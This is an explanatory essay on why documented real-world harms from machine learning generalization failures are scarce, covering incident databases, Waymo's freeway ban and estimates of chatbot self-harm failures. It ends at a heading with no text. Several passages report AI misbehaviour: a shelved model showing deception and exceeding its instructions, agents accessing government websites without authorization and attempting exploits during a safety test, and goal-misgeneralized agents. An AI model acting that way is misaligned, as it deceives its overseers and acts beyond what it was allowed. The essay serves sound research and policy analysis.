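# Why documented real-world harms from machine learning generalization failures are scarce

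## What a generalization failure is, and what the public record holds

A machine learning system learns its behaviour from examples and works best on cases that resemble them, but the cases it handles in use often do not. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it is used on. A *generalization failure* occurs when that difference makes the system perform worse or behave in a way nobody intended. Researchers regularly produce such failures in the laboratory, but few public documents trace a real injury or loss to one. The harms may be rare, unrecorded, or recorded under other names. The explanation matters to regulators, who have to decide what companies must report, and to the dispute over *alignment risk*, the risk that capable AI systems will cause serious harm by pursuing goals their developers and users did not intend.

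### Shifts in the data

A machine learning system observes an input x and should predict an outcome y. The training data follow a joint distribution P_train(x, y), and the cases in use follow P_use(x, y). A distribution shift is a difference between the two. Because P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x), a shift can change how often each kind of input occurs, P(x), the outcomes that go with each input, P(y | x), or both.

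In a *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. For example, a program that classifies photographs of skin lesions might err on 5% of clinic photographs and 30% of phone photographs. If clinic photographs made up 95% of its training data, its error rate on that mix would be 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 30%, or 6.25%. If patients then began sending in their own pictures, and half of all pictures came from phones, the error rate would rise to 17.5%, even though the correct diagnosis for any given picture had not changed.

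*Concept drift* is a change in the relation between a model's inputs and the correct output. For example, a model trained on last year's used-car sales might value a five-year-old diesel at 12,000 euros. If the city then bans diesels, the same car might sell for only 8,000, even though the mix of cars for sale has not changed.

Real shifts often combine covariate shift and concept drift. An operator can detect covariate shift from the inputs alone, but needs the true outcomes to detect concept drift. Those outcomes can take years to arrive for a loan, and may never arrive for a job applicant the model rejected.

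A system may cope well with a shift, but its training performance is a poor guide to whether it will. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal explanation. Two versions of a model may both score well on the training data but behave differently on later data. Which version the developer gets depends on the model's inductive biases (its built-in leaning towards some solutions over others) and on chance, such as the random numbers that start the training run.

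### Broken skills and wrong goals

The familiar kind of generalization failure is a capability failure, in which the system does something useless or plainly wrong. A stranger kind is *goal misgeneralization*, in which the system stays competent but pursues a goal that nobody intended.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) took the term from Shah's group and gave the first experimental demonstrations. Its main example uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent, a program that learns from rewards by trial and error, starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. In every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally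 ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. If the agent had died or got stuck on the way, that would have been a capability failure instead.

Langosco and colleagues call the coin the intended objective, R, and the end of the level the behavioural objective, R′. The two always coincided during training, so the agent earned the same reward for pursuing either one. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result. But a developer has to know which coincidence to break, which is much easier in a video game with one coin than in a hospital.

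In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small gap may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava, so the standard agent probably got most of its coins because they happened to be on its route. Counting good outcomes can therefore almost completely hide the fact that an agent has the wrong goal.

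Goal misgeneralization is a strict subset of generalization failures, and Shah and colleagues argue that it can also be the worse kind. In their test, an agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. It got stuck and earned roughly zero reward when the researchers flipped its view upside down. But when they replaced the expert with a partner that took the wrong order, the agent followed competently and accumulated negative rewards. This is a fair argument about what very capable systems might do, but it has little bearing on today's injuries, because a heavy machine that stops behaving coherently can hurt people too.

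### What the two main databases count

Claims about real harm draw mostly on two public collections. The AI Incident Database, a project of the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, takes submissions from volunteers, and human editors review them. The *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, run by the intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), uses language models to sort news articles, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

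The AI Incident Database and the OECD differ in how they classify near misses, meaning events that could have caused harm but did not. The database counts both alleged harm and alleged near harm as incidents. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) reserves "incident" for actual harm and puts near misses under "hazard", its term for anything that could plausibly lead to an incident. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) gives the sizes of both collections for spring 2026.

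| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Actual harm | incident | incident |
| Near miss | incident | hazard |
| Harm that has yet to occur | "issue" | hazard, if plausible |
| Size in spring 2026 | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |
| Newest figure | incident number 1828, mid-November 2026 | about 19,565 incidents and hazards together, early December 2026 |

Among the newest figures, 1828 is the label on an entry, not a total, and the OECD gives its December figure without a breakdown. The spring figures are still the ones to use if the breakdown matters.

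None of these is a count of injuries and losses. More than a third of the OECD's spring entries were hazards, and even a general warning about AI can qualify as one. Under 2 December 2026, the OECD monitor lists as hazards Elon Musk's warning that AI could lead to human extinction and the Greek prime minister's warning to students about deepfakes. One set of tags in the AI Incident Database sorts 100 incidents by whether harm occurred. Annotators tagged 41 as harm and 15 as near misses, and could not tell for the other 44.

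Generalization failures also make up a minority of the recorded incidents. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, grouped the 148 incidents that the database added from May to July 2026. Scams and impersonation account for 27, political influence operations for 25, and synthetic sexual imagery for 12. Most of those 64 entries describe people who used a working system to deceive or abuse someone. Another 19 concern errors in formal records, such as court filings that cite nonexistent cases, and these could be generalization failures or ordinary chatbot errors. The most likely candidates are among the 18 entries on machines in the physical world, which include a delivery robot that reportedly failed to detect glass and hit a bus shelter, and a driverless car that entered a flooded road. Atherton warns that the groups partly reflect what the editors happened to research, so the proportions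 are weak evidence of how often each harm occurs.

Those groups are themes rather than causes. The database also hosts a scheme for classifying technical causes, with labels such as "distributional bias", but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that nobody has applied that scheme, or any of the others, to the whole database. So nobody can count incidents caused by distribution shift simply by filtering the record.

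### What is scarce

Few cases meet all four of these conditions: the system was in real use, somebody suffered an injury or a loss, a public source describes the event, and someone has traced the harm to a difference between training and use.

Cases that combine real use, real harm and a traced cause are hard to find, but cases that meet only some of these conditions are common. The databases contain thousands if the cause need not be traced. Many more appear in the research literature if real use and real harm are not required, because studies often measure drops in accuracy under a shift. Langosco and colleagues describe such problems as frequent in reinforcement learning, the branch of the field that trains by reward.

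In 2023, Rose Hadshar was collecting evidence on claims about AI risk for a project with the research group AI Impacts. Hadshar asked readers of two online forums for their strongest real-world examples of problems such as goal misgeneralization, power-seeking and *specification gaming*, where a system exploits a flaw in the objective its designers wrote down. Hadshar noted that good collections of examples already existed, but almost everything in them came from demonstrations and toy environments. The incident databases held many real events, but little information connecting them to any particular kind of failure.

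None of the examples offered in the replies involved an injury or a financial loss. One respondent described a robot vacuum cleaner whose owner had rewarded speed and penalized bumps. It learned to drive backwards because it had no bumper sensors at the back. The same respondent listed Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had produced insistent claims that a date in December 2022 was still in the future, as well as threats against a philosophy professor. Someone else pointed to machine learning tools that speed up machine learning research. Another respondent guessed that the Bing episodes were cases of unintended generalization, but added that outsiders did not know how Microsoft had trained the model or what the training had rewarded.

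Hadshar's complaint fits the research papers of the time. Shah and colleagues describe the agent with the coloured spheres as an example found "in the wild", but it acted in a simulated world, and the phrase means only that nobody had designed the setting to bring the failure out. Their example closest to a product is InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, and that gave informative answers even when these were harmful. In 2025, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* still used the coin example to explain goal misgeneralization. Cases from outside the laboratory have since appeared, including AI Incident Database entry 1828, about AI agents that attempted exploits on a research organization's website during a safety test.

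### Three cars on Route 101

Driverless cars should be a good place to find the missing kind of case, since they operate on public roads under a regulator and people film them. On 5 November 2026, three cars from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In a separate incident, a Waymo car appeared to try to get around a traffic break, in which highway patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways, effective 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the department's stated reason was "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" where people were working.

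The incidents were recurring. The department had already imposed restrictions after similar events on 18 May, and a recall of nearly 4,000 cars followed in June. The AI Incident Database has an entry for closed construction zones in Arizona and California, with an incident date of 11 April. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that after the November order, Waymo stopped freeway rides in every market where it offered them.

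Few machine learning failures are this well documented. The cars were in ordinary commercial service, and the place, the dates and the regulator's reasoning are all public. The case still fails two of the four conditions. The department acted on a hazard, and the press coverage reports no injury and no finding that a distribution shift was the cause.

Distribution shift is an obvious possible cause. Construction closures are temporary, and crews lay them out differently from one night to the next, so a car may well encounter an arrangement unlike anything in its training data. But the cars could also have relied on an outdated map, missed the cones because of a sensor fault, or followed a hand-written rule that gave the wrong answer here. Someone watching from the roadside couldn't tell which of these had happened.

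Whether the event is counted depends on the definition used. It caused no harm, so it is a hazard under the OECD's definitions, though the AI Incident Database would class it as an incident. It would probably fall outside the European Union AI Act's definition of a "serious incident", which Sidhu and colleagues read as resting mainly on harm that has already happened. California's restriction stays in place until Waymo shows the department that it has taken effective corrective action, which the company could do without anyone publishing why the cars drove in.

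## Three explanations for the thin record

The Route 101 case fits all three explanations. The cars hurt nobody, and California had them off its freeways within a week, as one would expect if harms are rare because people catch failures early. But the case became public because it happened on a road, where passers-by could film it. They could not have seen a loan model wrongly rejecting applicants, so harms may be common but unrecorded. The state's order concerns "incursions" into construction zones, so a search for "distribution shift" would miss it and might miss many other cases recorded in other terms.

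### The harms are rare

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest version of this view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that AI will spread over decades, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it without drastic new policies. Their argument would also explain a thin incident record, though they did not write it for that purpose.

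"AI as Normal Technology" begins with the gap between building a model and using it. According to a later guide in the newsletter of the same name, benefits and risks are "realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". Companies, institutions and governments therefore have many chances to intervene before anyone is harmed.

One such chance is the decision to use a simpler model. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether they will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most of these relied on decades-old statistical methods and a small set of hand-picked inputs. They think safety is a major reason, because the more complex a model is, the harder it is for testers to foresee every condition it will meet in use. On this view, deployers avoid complex models partly because they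 fear a distribution shift, so the least predictable models are rarely used where mistakes would do the most harm. This protection is only partial, because concept drift can make a simple regression fail too.

Organizations also reduce the risk of harm by making a system prove itself in minor jobs before they trust it with important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they gave it anything serious to do. Driverless cars went through a similar process over more than two decades. Developers repeatedly let the cars drive in somewhat more realistic conditions, collected data there and improved the system. Each round brought the training data closer to the roads the cars would meet next.

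Once a system is in use, operators can audit it, monitor it for unusual behaviour, and add circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that another common safeguard, having a human approve every decision, works in most settings, since the reviewer either approves decisions without properly checking them or makes the product too slow to compete with a less safe one.

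Narayanan and Kapoor also think carelessness costs companies money. Waymo expanded cautiously and leads the driverless taxi business. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that differences in safety helped cause these outcomes. But they concede that the incentive to be careful depends on people being able to trace a harm to the product, which is fairly easy in transport and extremely hard in social media. Their argument is therefore much stronger for cars than for systems whose victims cannot tell what harmed them.

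### Waymo's crashes and OpenAI's shelved model

The best numbers for the view that harms are rare also come from driving. Waymo analysed 271.3 million miles that its cars had driven without a human driver through June 2026, and found 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers. That is 82% fewer, or about 180 crashes instead of the roughly 1,020 that human drivers would have had over the same distance.

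Waymo did this analysis itself, although its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals and outsiders can download the data. To estimate the human crash rate, it took police-reported crashes and total mileage from the counties where it operates, kept only passenger vehicles, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It then raised the rate to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that the US road safety agency estimates are never reported to police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 3.77 × 0.68, or 2.56 crashes per million miles, and the reduction would still be 74%, compared with 82%.

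An outside study found a smaller reduction in crashes. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers. In Austin, however, the institute found a higher crash rate for Waymo than for human drivers, while Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes there. Both results could be right, since the institute also counted crashes without injuries and covered a different period.

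These figures are good evidence that a careful operator can put a learned system on public roads and reduce injuries overall. They are much weaker evidence about generalization failures, because Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault and sorts them by type, such as collisions at intersections, rather than by cause. Some of the roughly 180 crashes may have happened because a Waymo car encountered a situation unlike its training data, and others because a human driver hit the car.

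The figures also come from a restricted setting. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars travel only on pre-mapped urban roads. Limiting where a system operates is one way deployers prevent harm, which fits the view that harms are rare. But it also means that the 82% figure is little evidence about a company with looser limits. It is no evidence about closures like the one on Route 101, because the comparison covers only surface streets.

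OpenAI offered a different kind of evidence on 28 September 2026, when it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Japan Today) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance that ability against unauthorized behaviour.

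This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. They regard deception by AI models as an engineering problem that developers should deal with before and during deployment, and here a developer found it before release. Any harm the model might have done to customers never happened, so no database can count it. If developers often catch such problems before release, the record is thin partly because they are succeeding.

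OpenAI has not publicly traced Astra's faults to a distribution shift, and the training itself could have rewarded them. The company caught these faults in testing, but other problems had already reached the outside world. Japan Today also reports that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some instances by accessing government websites without authorization.

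A model can cause trouble before it reaches customers. The agents in entry 1828 of the AI Incident Database attempted their exploits during a safety test. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) accordingly sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. This weakens the claim that risks arise only at deployment, unless "deployment" includes a company's own tests.

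Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for holding the model back but argues that a private company should not make that choice. If harms are rare because developers choose to be careful, they could become more common when a developer is short of money or behind a competitor.

### The harms go unrecorded

People who run or study incident databases tend to be more suspicious of a thin record, since they know how much it depends on news coverage and volunteers. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with them about news coverage. They value the AI Incident Database but note that its incidents come from news reports rather than research, so each has passed through the "selective and biased process" by which events become news.

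Several things have to happen before a harm is recorded, starting with somebody noticing it. Road crashes are easy to notice because they are loud, leave damage, and often give someone a reason to contact an insurer. Yet by the estimate Waymo used, about a third of injury crashes go unreported to the police. When a model wrongly refuses someone a loan, that person may see only a short letter, with no sign that a model was involved or that it made a mistake. The share of such harms that goes unreported is probably much larger than a third, though this is an inference, not a measurement.

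Driverless cars show how much compulsory reporting can change a record. Under a federal order, their operators must report any physical contact that causes, or allegedly causes, property damage, injury or death. Excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% of those Waymo reported changed each vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour. Most human drivers would never report such a bump. Raw counts can therefore make driverless cars seem unusually prone to collisions, mainly because they are subject to a stricter reporting rule.

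AI developers' own failures are harder for outsiders to see. The public learned of OpenAI's wandering agents because the company disclosed them, and OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved Astra only after *The Wall Street Journal* reported it, as Ray notes. Some comparable events at AI companies have probably never become public.

An empty record alone can't support this explanation, because the record would be just as empty if there were no harms. Its defenders need independent evidence of the missing cases, such as an audit that looks for failures directly. The explanation is more believable for some harms than for others. Thousands of slightly worse medical or lending decisions could easily leave no trace, but a large explosion or a sudden bank failure would bring investigators, insurers and lawyers.

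### The harms have other names

The remaining possibility is that the cases have already been recorded, but under headings such as bias, malfunction, user error or misconduct. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that AI systems in real use often do not work, and that researchers, journalists and policymakers pay too little attention to this. The fallacy is to assume that a system does what its makers promise, which leads people to ask whether it is fair or ethical without first asking whether it works.

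Raji and colleagues sort such failures into four groups: impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment, and misleading claims about what a system can do. Trouble with unfamiliar conditions is only one item under failures after deployment. If people already overlook plain malfunctions, they are even less likely to record that a distribution shift caused one.

Suppose the skin-lesion program from the previous section, which is wrong far more often on phone photographs than on clinic ones, misses a patient's cancer in a phone photograph. The patient's lawyer calls it a misdiagnosis. If the patients who send in phone photographs are mostly poor, a journalist may report it as bias. The manufacturer blames user error because the manual says to use clinic photographs, and the patient's clinic disciplines a nurse for ignoring the manual. All four could be right without using the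 term "distribution shift".

Something similar happened with a real product. Epic, a hospital software maker, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the tool seemed highly accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of sepsis cases in hospitals and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis. That input is very useful for identifying sepsis in old records but useless for early warning, because doctors prescribe the antibiotics after they have spotted the problem. The tool therefore had different information in use than in training, and it performed far worse as a result. A hospital could reasonably record this as poor testing or a defective product.

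Narayanan and Kapoor cite the sepsis tool to explain why organizations are slow to adopt complex models, but hospitals were already using it, so caution sometimes fails. The case is still not a fully documented harm, because Narayanan and Kapoor do not identify a patient who suffered from a missed warning.

They also suggest a cause for the strange behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which one of Hadshar's respondents had guessed was an example of unintended generalization. The developers evidently had not expected conversations to last more than a handful of turns, and the chatbot behaved erratically in long ones. If so, a shift in the inputs caused the behaviour, but most people remember the episode as a chatbot being rude. Similarly, a judge who punishes a lawyer for citing nonexistent cases has little reason to ask how the lawyer's request differed from the chatbot's training data.

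This explanation is also easy to overuse. No new case is exactly like the old ones, so a determined analyst could blame almost any machine learning error on a distribution shift. The label is useful only if the system would have done better on a case that resembled its training data. The sepsis tool meets this condition, because it did well when the antibiotics input was available. For many entries in the incident databases, nobody outside the company could check this.

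### What better reporting would reveal

The three explanations are compatible. Let H be the number of harms that generalization failures cause, p the share of them that enter the public record under any name, and q the share of those entries that correctly name the cause. The number of cases that a search would find is then

visible cases = H × p × q.

The record could be thin because few harms occur (low H), because few of them are recorded (low p), or because few of the recorded harms are identified as generalization failures (low q). The product p × q is the recording probability, the chance that a harm enters the public record with the right cause attached.

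The invented numbers below describe three worlds that look identical today because each has ten visible cases. The last two columns show how many cases would be visible if a reform raised only p or only q to 80%.

| Main reason for the thin record | H | p | q | Visible today | If p rises to 80% | If q rises to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms are rare | 40 | 50% | 50% | 10 | 16 | 16 |
| Harms go unrecorded | 1,000 | 2% | 50% | 10 | 400 | 16 |
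| Harms have other names | 1,000 | 50% | 2% | 10 | 16 | 400 |

Better reporting should turn up few new cases if the harms are rare, and many if they go unrecorded. If they are recorded under other names, the total number of entries should change much less, but investigators who reviewed the old entries would reclassify many of them as generalization failures.

A rule that only requires more reports cannot distinguish between all three explanations. In the table, such a rule produces 16 visible cases whether harms are rare or reported under other names. A regulator who concluded from those 16 cases that harms were rare could be underestimating them by a factor of 25. The reports would also have to describe the cause in enough detail for someone to classify each case.

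Even a sharp rise in reports would not necessarily mean that systems had become less safe. A strict reporting rule brings in trivial events, as it did with Waymo's low-speed bumps, so injuries and losses are a better measure. Reports can also rise because use is growing. Waymo points out that more driving brings more collisions even if the rate per mile is falling, and the same applies to chatbots and medical software.

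The mix of explanations probably differs from one field to another. For driverless cars, nearly all injury crashes should be on record, because the law requires operators to report them and the cars' sensors record them. It is unclear whether generalization failures cause few of these crashes or whether the reports describe such failures in other terms. For loans, hiring and social media, the share of harms that get recorded may be very low, so a short list of known cases is weak evidence that harms are rare.

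### Where the explanations part

Four points would decide between the explanations in any given field. The first is whether every injury must be reported. If so, a short list suggests that injuries are few, but it is weak evidence of that when reports depend on a victim who suspects a model and a journalist who takes an interest.

Attribution matters because an injury report may not state the cause. Narayanan and Kapoor say it is relatively straightforward to attribute a transport accident to a product failure, but that doesn't establish why the product failed, as with the accident on Route 101. Medical device reports have the same problem.

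Some harms and benefits appear only in a comparison. Waymo calculates that its cars avoided 841 injury crashes, but nobody can identify those crashes, because the figure is a difference between two rates. The same would be true of extra injuries. If a diagnostic program raised the rate of missed cancers from 5% to 6%, it would have caused one in six of the missed cancers, but no patient could know whether theirs was one of them.

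The last explanation is that developers and deployers hold test results, usage logs and training data that outsiders cannot see. If those files record many injuries and losses that never became public, the harms are not rare. If auditors searched the complete files and found hardly any, that would be much better evidence of safety than the small number of news stories.

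## How many harms reach the public record

Outsiders cannot search the companies' files, but they can try to estimate how much the public record leaves out. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass to enter a public incident database. They give no pass rates, so the ones below are only illustrative.

| Filter | What has to happen | Illustrative pass rate | Left of 1,000 harms |
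|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm is noticeable | 40% | 400 |
| Attribution | Someone recognizes it as an AI failure | 30% | 120 |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and the record survives | 60% | 72 |
| Disclosure | The record reaches a person who reports it | 30% | 22 |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | 50% | 11 |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | 80% | 9 |

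Each of the six filters in this example lets at least 30% of harms through, but fewer than 1% pass all six because the losses multiply. The people who run a database control only the last two filters. If they found and accepted every report, they would still have only 22 of the 1,000 harms.

Even those nine entries may not list a generalization failure as the cause. If half did, a search for such failures would find four or five.

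Some kinds of harm are much more likely than others to reach the public record. Mengesha and colleagues think sudden, dramatic events are the most likely to be recorded, particularly if they clearly involve AI, happen in a regulated industry and affect an English speaker who has money and is willing to complain. Their examples are a fatal driverless-car crash that a regulator investigates and a US chatbot whose shocking reply goes viral. Cases of algorithmic bias that victims take to court have a moderate chance of being recorded.

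Slow and diffuse harms are the least likely to reach the public record, especially in remote or marginalized communities. Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalizes residents of certain postcodes. No resident can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

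These differences can make rare harms look common. Suppose a country has 100 sudden harms with a 90% chance of passing each filter, and 1,000 slow harms with the pass rates in the table. About 53 of the sudden harms and 9 of the slow ones would reach the database. Sudden harms would look about six times as common as slow ones, although they were a tenth as common.

Incident databases exclude some slow harms even if somebody reports them. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) analysed 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and a similar collection called AIAAIC. Both define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC adds that it must be sudden, so harms that build up over months or years rarely appear in either. Concept drift can easily cause that kind of harm. For example, a valuation model may get slightly worse every month as the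 housing market changes, without any one valuation standing out.

### Who fills the databases

By spring 2026 the AI Incident Database had received 5,866 submissions, and 123 named people had made 4,932 of them, or 84%. Most contributors read about an incident and submit the article, though some also run keyword searches or use translation software to find cases in other languages.

That is an average of 40 submissions per named person, but Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) found in *From Incidents to Insights* that most submitters had sent in a single report and a handful had sent in hundreds. The most prolific were current or former editors of the database. Whether an incident is recorded there can therefore depend on what a small group of people happen to read.

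Incident databases depend partly on what journalists cover. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a comparison of 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, notes that these databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. Its data link OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. That could reflect how many people use ChatGPT, or how many journalists write about it, as much as any difference in safety.

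More specialized collections have the same problem. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) describes a catalogue of failures involving AI agents that draws more entries from one independent research site than from any other source. The catalogue gives each event one record, regardless of the number of victims. Its total might therefore rise only because another researcher had started publishing, or fall despite one enormous incident.

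The OECD monitor relies on the same press, so it can miss most harms. It can also count some harms several times, because its software groups articles within a rolling four-day window and can record a follow-up story published a week later as a second incident.

Incident counts can differ greatly between collections, even for a single topic. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,331 incidents involving children, taking 1,143 from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and only 47 from the AI Incident Database. They excluded duplicates, so the 47 may leave out events the database shared with the other two. The gap is still a good reason not to treat any one collection's total as the number of harms.

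### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues also tried to estimate a total that they could not get from the databases. They considered conversations in which US users sought support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and asked how often the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

A search of the AI Incident Database returned two individual cases for 2024 and six for 2025. A search of the OECD monitor returned eight entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but removing duplicates and general articles left one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025.

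They then estimated the total from usage figures. They started with ChatGPT's weekly users, who numbered 140 million in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025. They assumed 18% were American and used ChatGPT's share of web traffic to scale the result up to all chatbots. This gave an estimate of weekly US users rising from about 34 million to 243 million over the period.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied that share to every chatbot and every month to estimate about 4 million exposed conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

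Finally, they used OpenAI's test results to estimate that the chatbot responded badly in about 60% of these conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. In January 2024, for example, 0.15% of 34 million users would give 51,000 conversations a week, and the chatbot would have responded badly in about 31,000 of them.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual cases, AI Incident Database | 2 | 6 |
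| Individual cases, OECD monitor | 1 | 3 |
| Exposed conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
| Failing conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Failures per exposed conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 |

The last row is a recalculation because the paper inverts the division, printing it as "3/1.7 = 0.55". The number of failing conversations rose by two thirds while the failure rate fell by 44%. Someone who looked only at the count would wrongly conclude that the average chatbot conversation was becoming more dangerous.

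Even this conclusion is uncertain. Mengesha and colleagues ran a simulation in which the harm figures could be off by a factor of about two and the exposure figures by a factor of about 1.5. Growing exposure with a falling failure rate received 58.6% of the weight, and a rising failure rate received 9.8%. The remaining 31.6% went to trends too weak to classify.

The 60% figure is the weakest part of the estimate. OpenAI picked test conversations that were likely to produce bad replies, and it warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". If bad replies were a tenth as common in ordinary conversations, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000 instead of 2.4 million and 4 million. OpenAI published the 0.15% figure in October 2025, but Mengesha and colleagues applied it to the whole of 2024 and to other companies' products, including companion apps popular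 with teenagers. OpenAI also cautions that the conversations counted in this figure are so rare that small changes in measurement can alter the numbers considerably.

Many users who received a bad reply will have come to no harm, so dividing the handful of database cases by 4 million does not give the probability that an injury is recorded. The comparison does support the narrower claim that bad replies almost never enter the record unless someone is physically hurt. Nobody knows how many people were hurt without a journalist or lawyer finding out about the chatbot.

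### Long conversations

Some of these failures may be generalization failures. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in common, short exchanges, and parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. The model might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first, then give an answer that goes against its safeguards after many messages over a long period.

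If the safety training consisted mostly of short exchanges, a very long conversation is a covariate shift, and because the model does better on conversations that resemble its training, its failure would count as a generalization failure. But OpenAI's account does not give the length of the training conversations, and a model might lose track of a long conversation even if it had trained on thousands of long ones.

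OpenAI has since worked on the problem. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports a 50% improvement in safe responses on the company's tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm.

Outside tests are less encouraging. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then refused each suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. In 99.7% of conversations, the chatbot recommended outside help in its first reply. One chatbot kept recommending it through an average of only 0.01 refusals, and another through 9.94. In all five available comparisons between two versions of a chatbot, the newer version stopped sooner.

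Giving up sooner is not necessarily a failure. Nepal and colleagues leave open how persistent a chatbot should be, and a developer might have decided that repeating a phone number ten times was unhelpful. But all 17 chatbots would have scored nearly perfectly on a test of first replies alone. The falling failure rate of 2025 may not have continued in 2026.

*SAFE-Teen* (2026), a study by Vals AI and Stanford University, examined 32,555 simulated conversations between chatbots and teenagers. When the teenager pushed back on an answer, failures involving diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points, unless the chatbot had instructions designed for teenage users. This is evidence that safeguards weaken when users push back, but only the developers can check whether such exchanges were unlike the training data.

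### Incidents per use

The self-harm estimate covers only one kind of failure. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to find out whether the most advanced AI systems were causing fewer incidents of all kinds relative to how much they were used. They built an incident index from the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish on things like banned accounts. Their usage index combined the number of users and messages, the amount of text processed, and business spending.

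Between 2023 and 2025, the incident index rose to 3.77 times its starting level and the usage index to 19.26 times. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80%. The rate still fell when the researchers removed any one of their data sources.

The same pattern could appear if a smaller share of incidents was being recorded. If the true rate of incidents had stayed constant, that share would have had to fall to about a fifth of its 2023 level to explain the whole drop. That is a large change for two years, but not an absurd one when the number of users is growing much faster than the amount volunteers can read. Without the AI Incident Database, the incident index rises to 5.94 times its starting level instead of 3.77. The database's count therefore grew more slowly than the other series, as one would expect if its contributors were falling behind.

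The other series are imperfect too. A company can ban more accounts because more people are misusing its product or because it has become stricter. The ratio is reasonable evidence that incidents grew more slowly than use, but weak evidence of how much safer the systems became.

### Two lists of faulty medical devices

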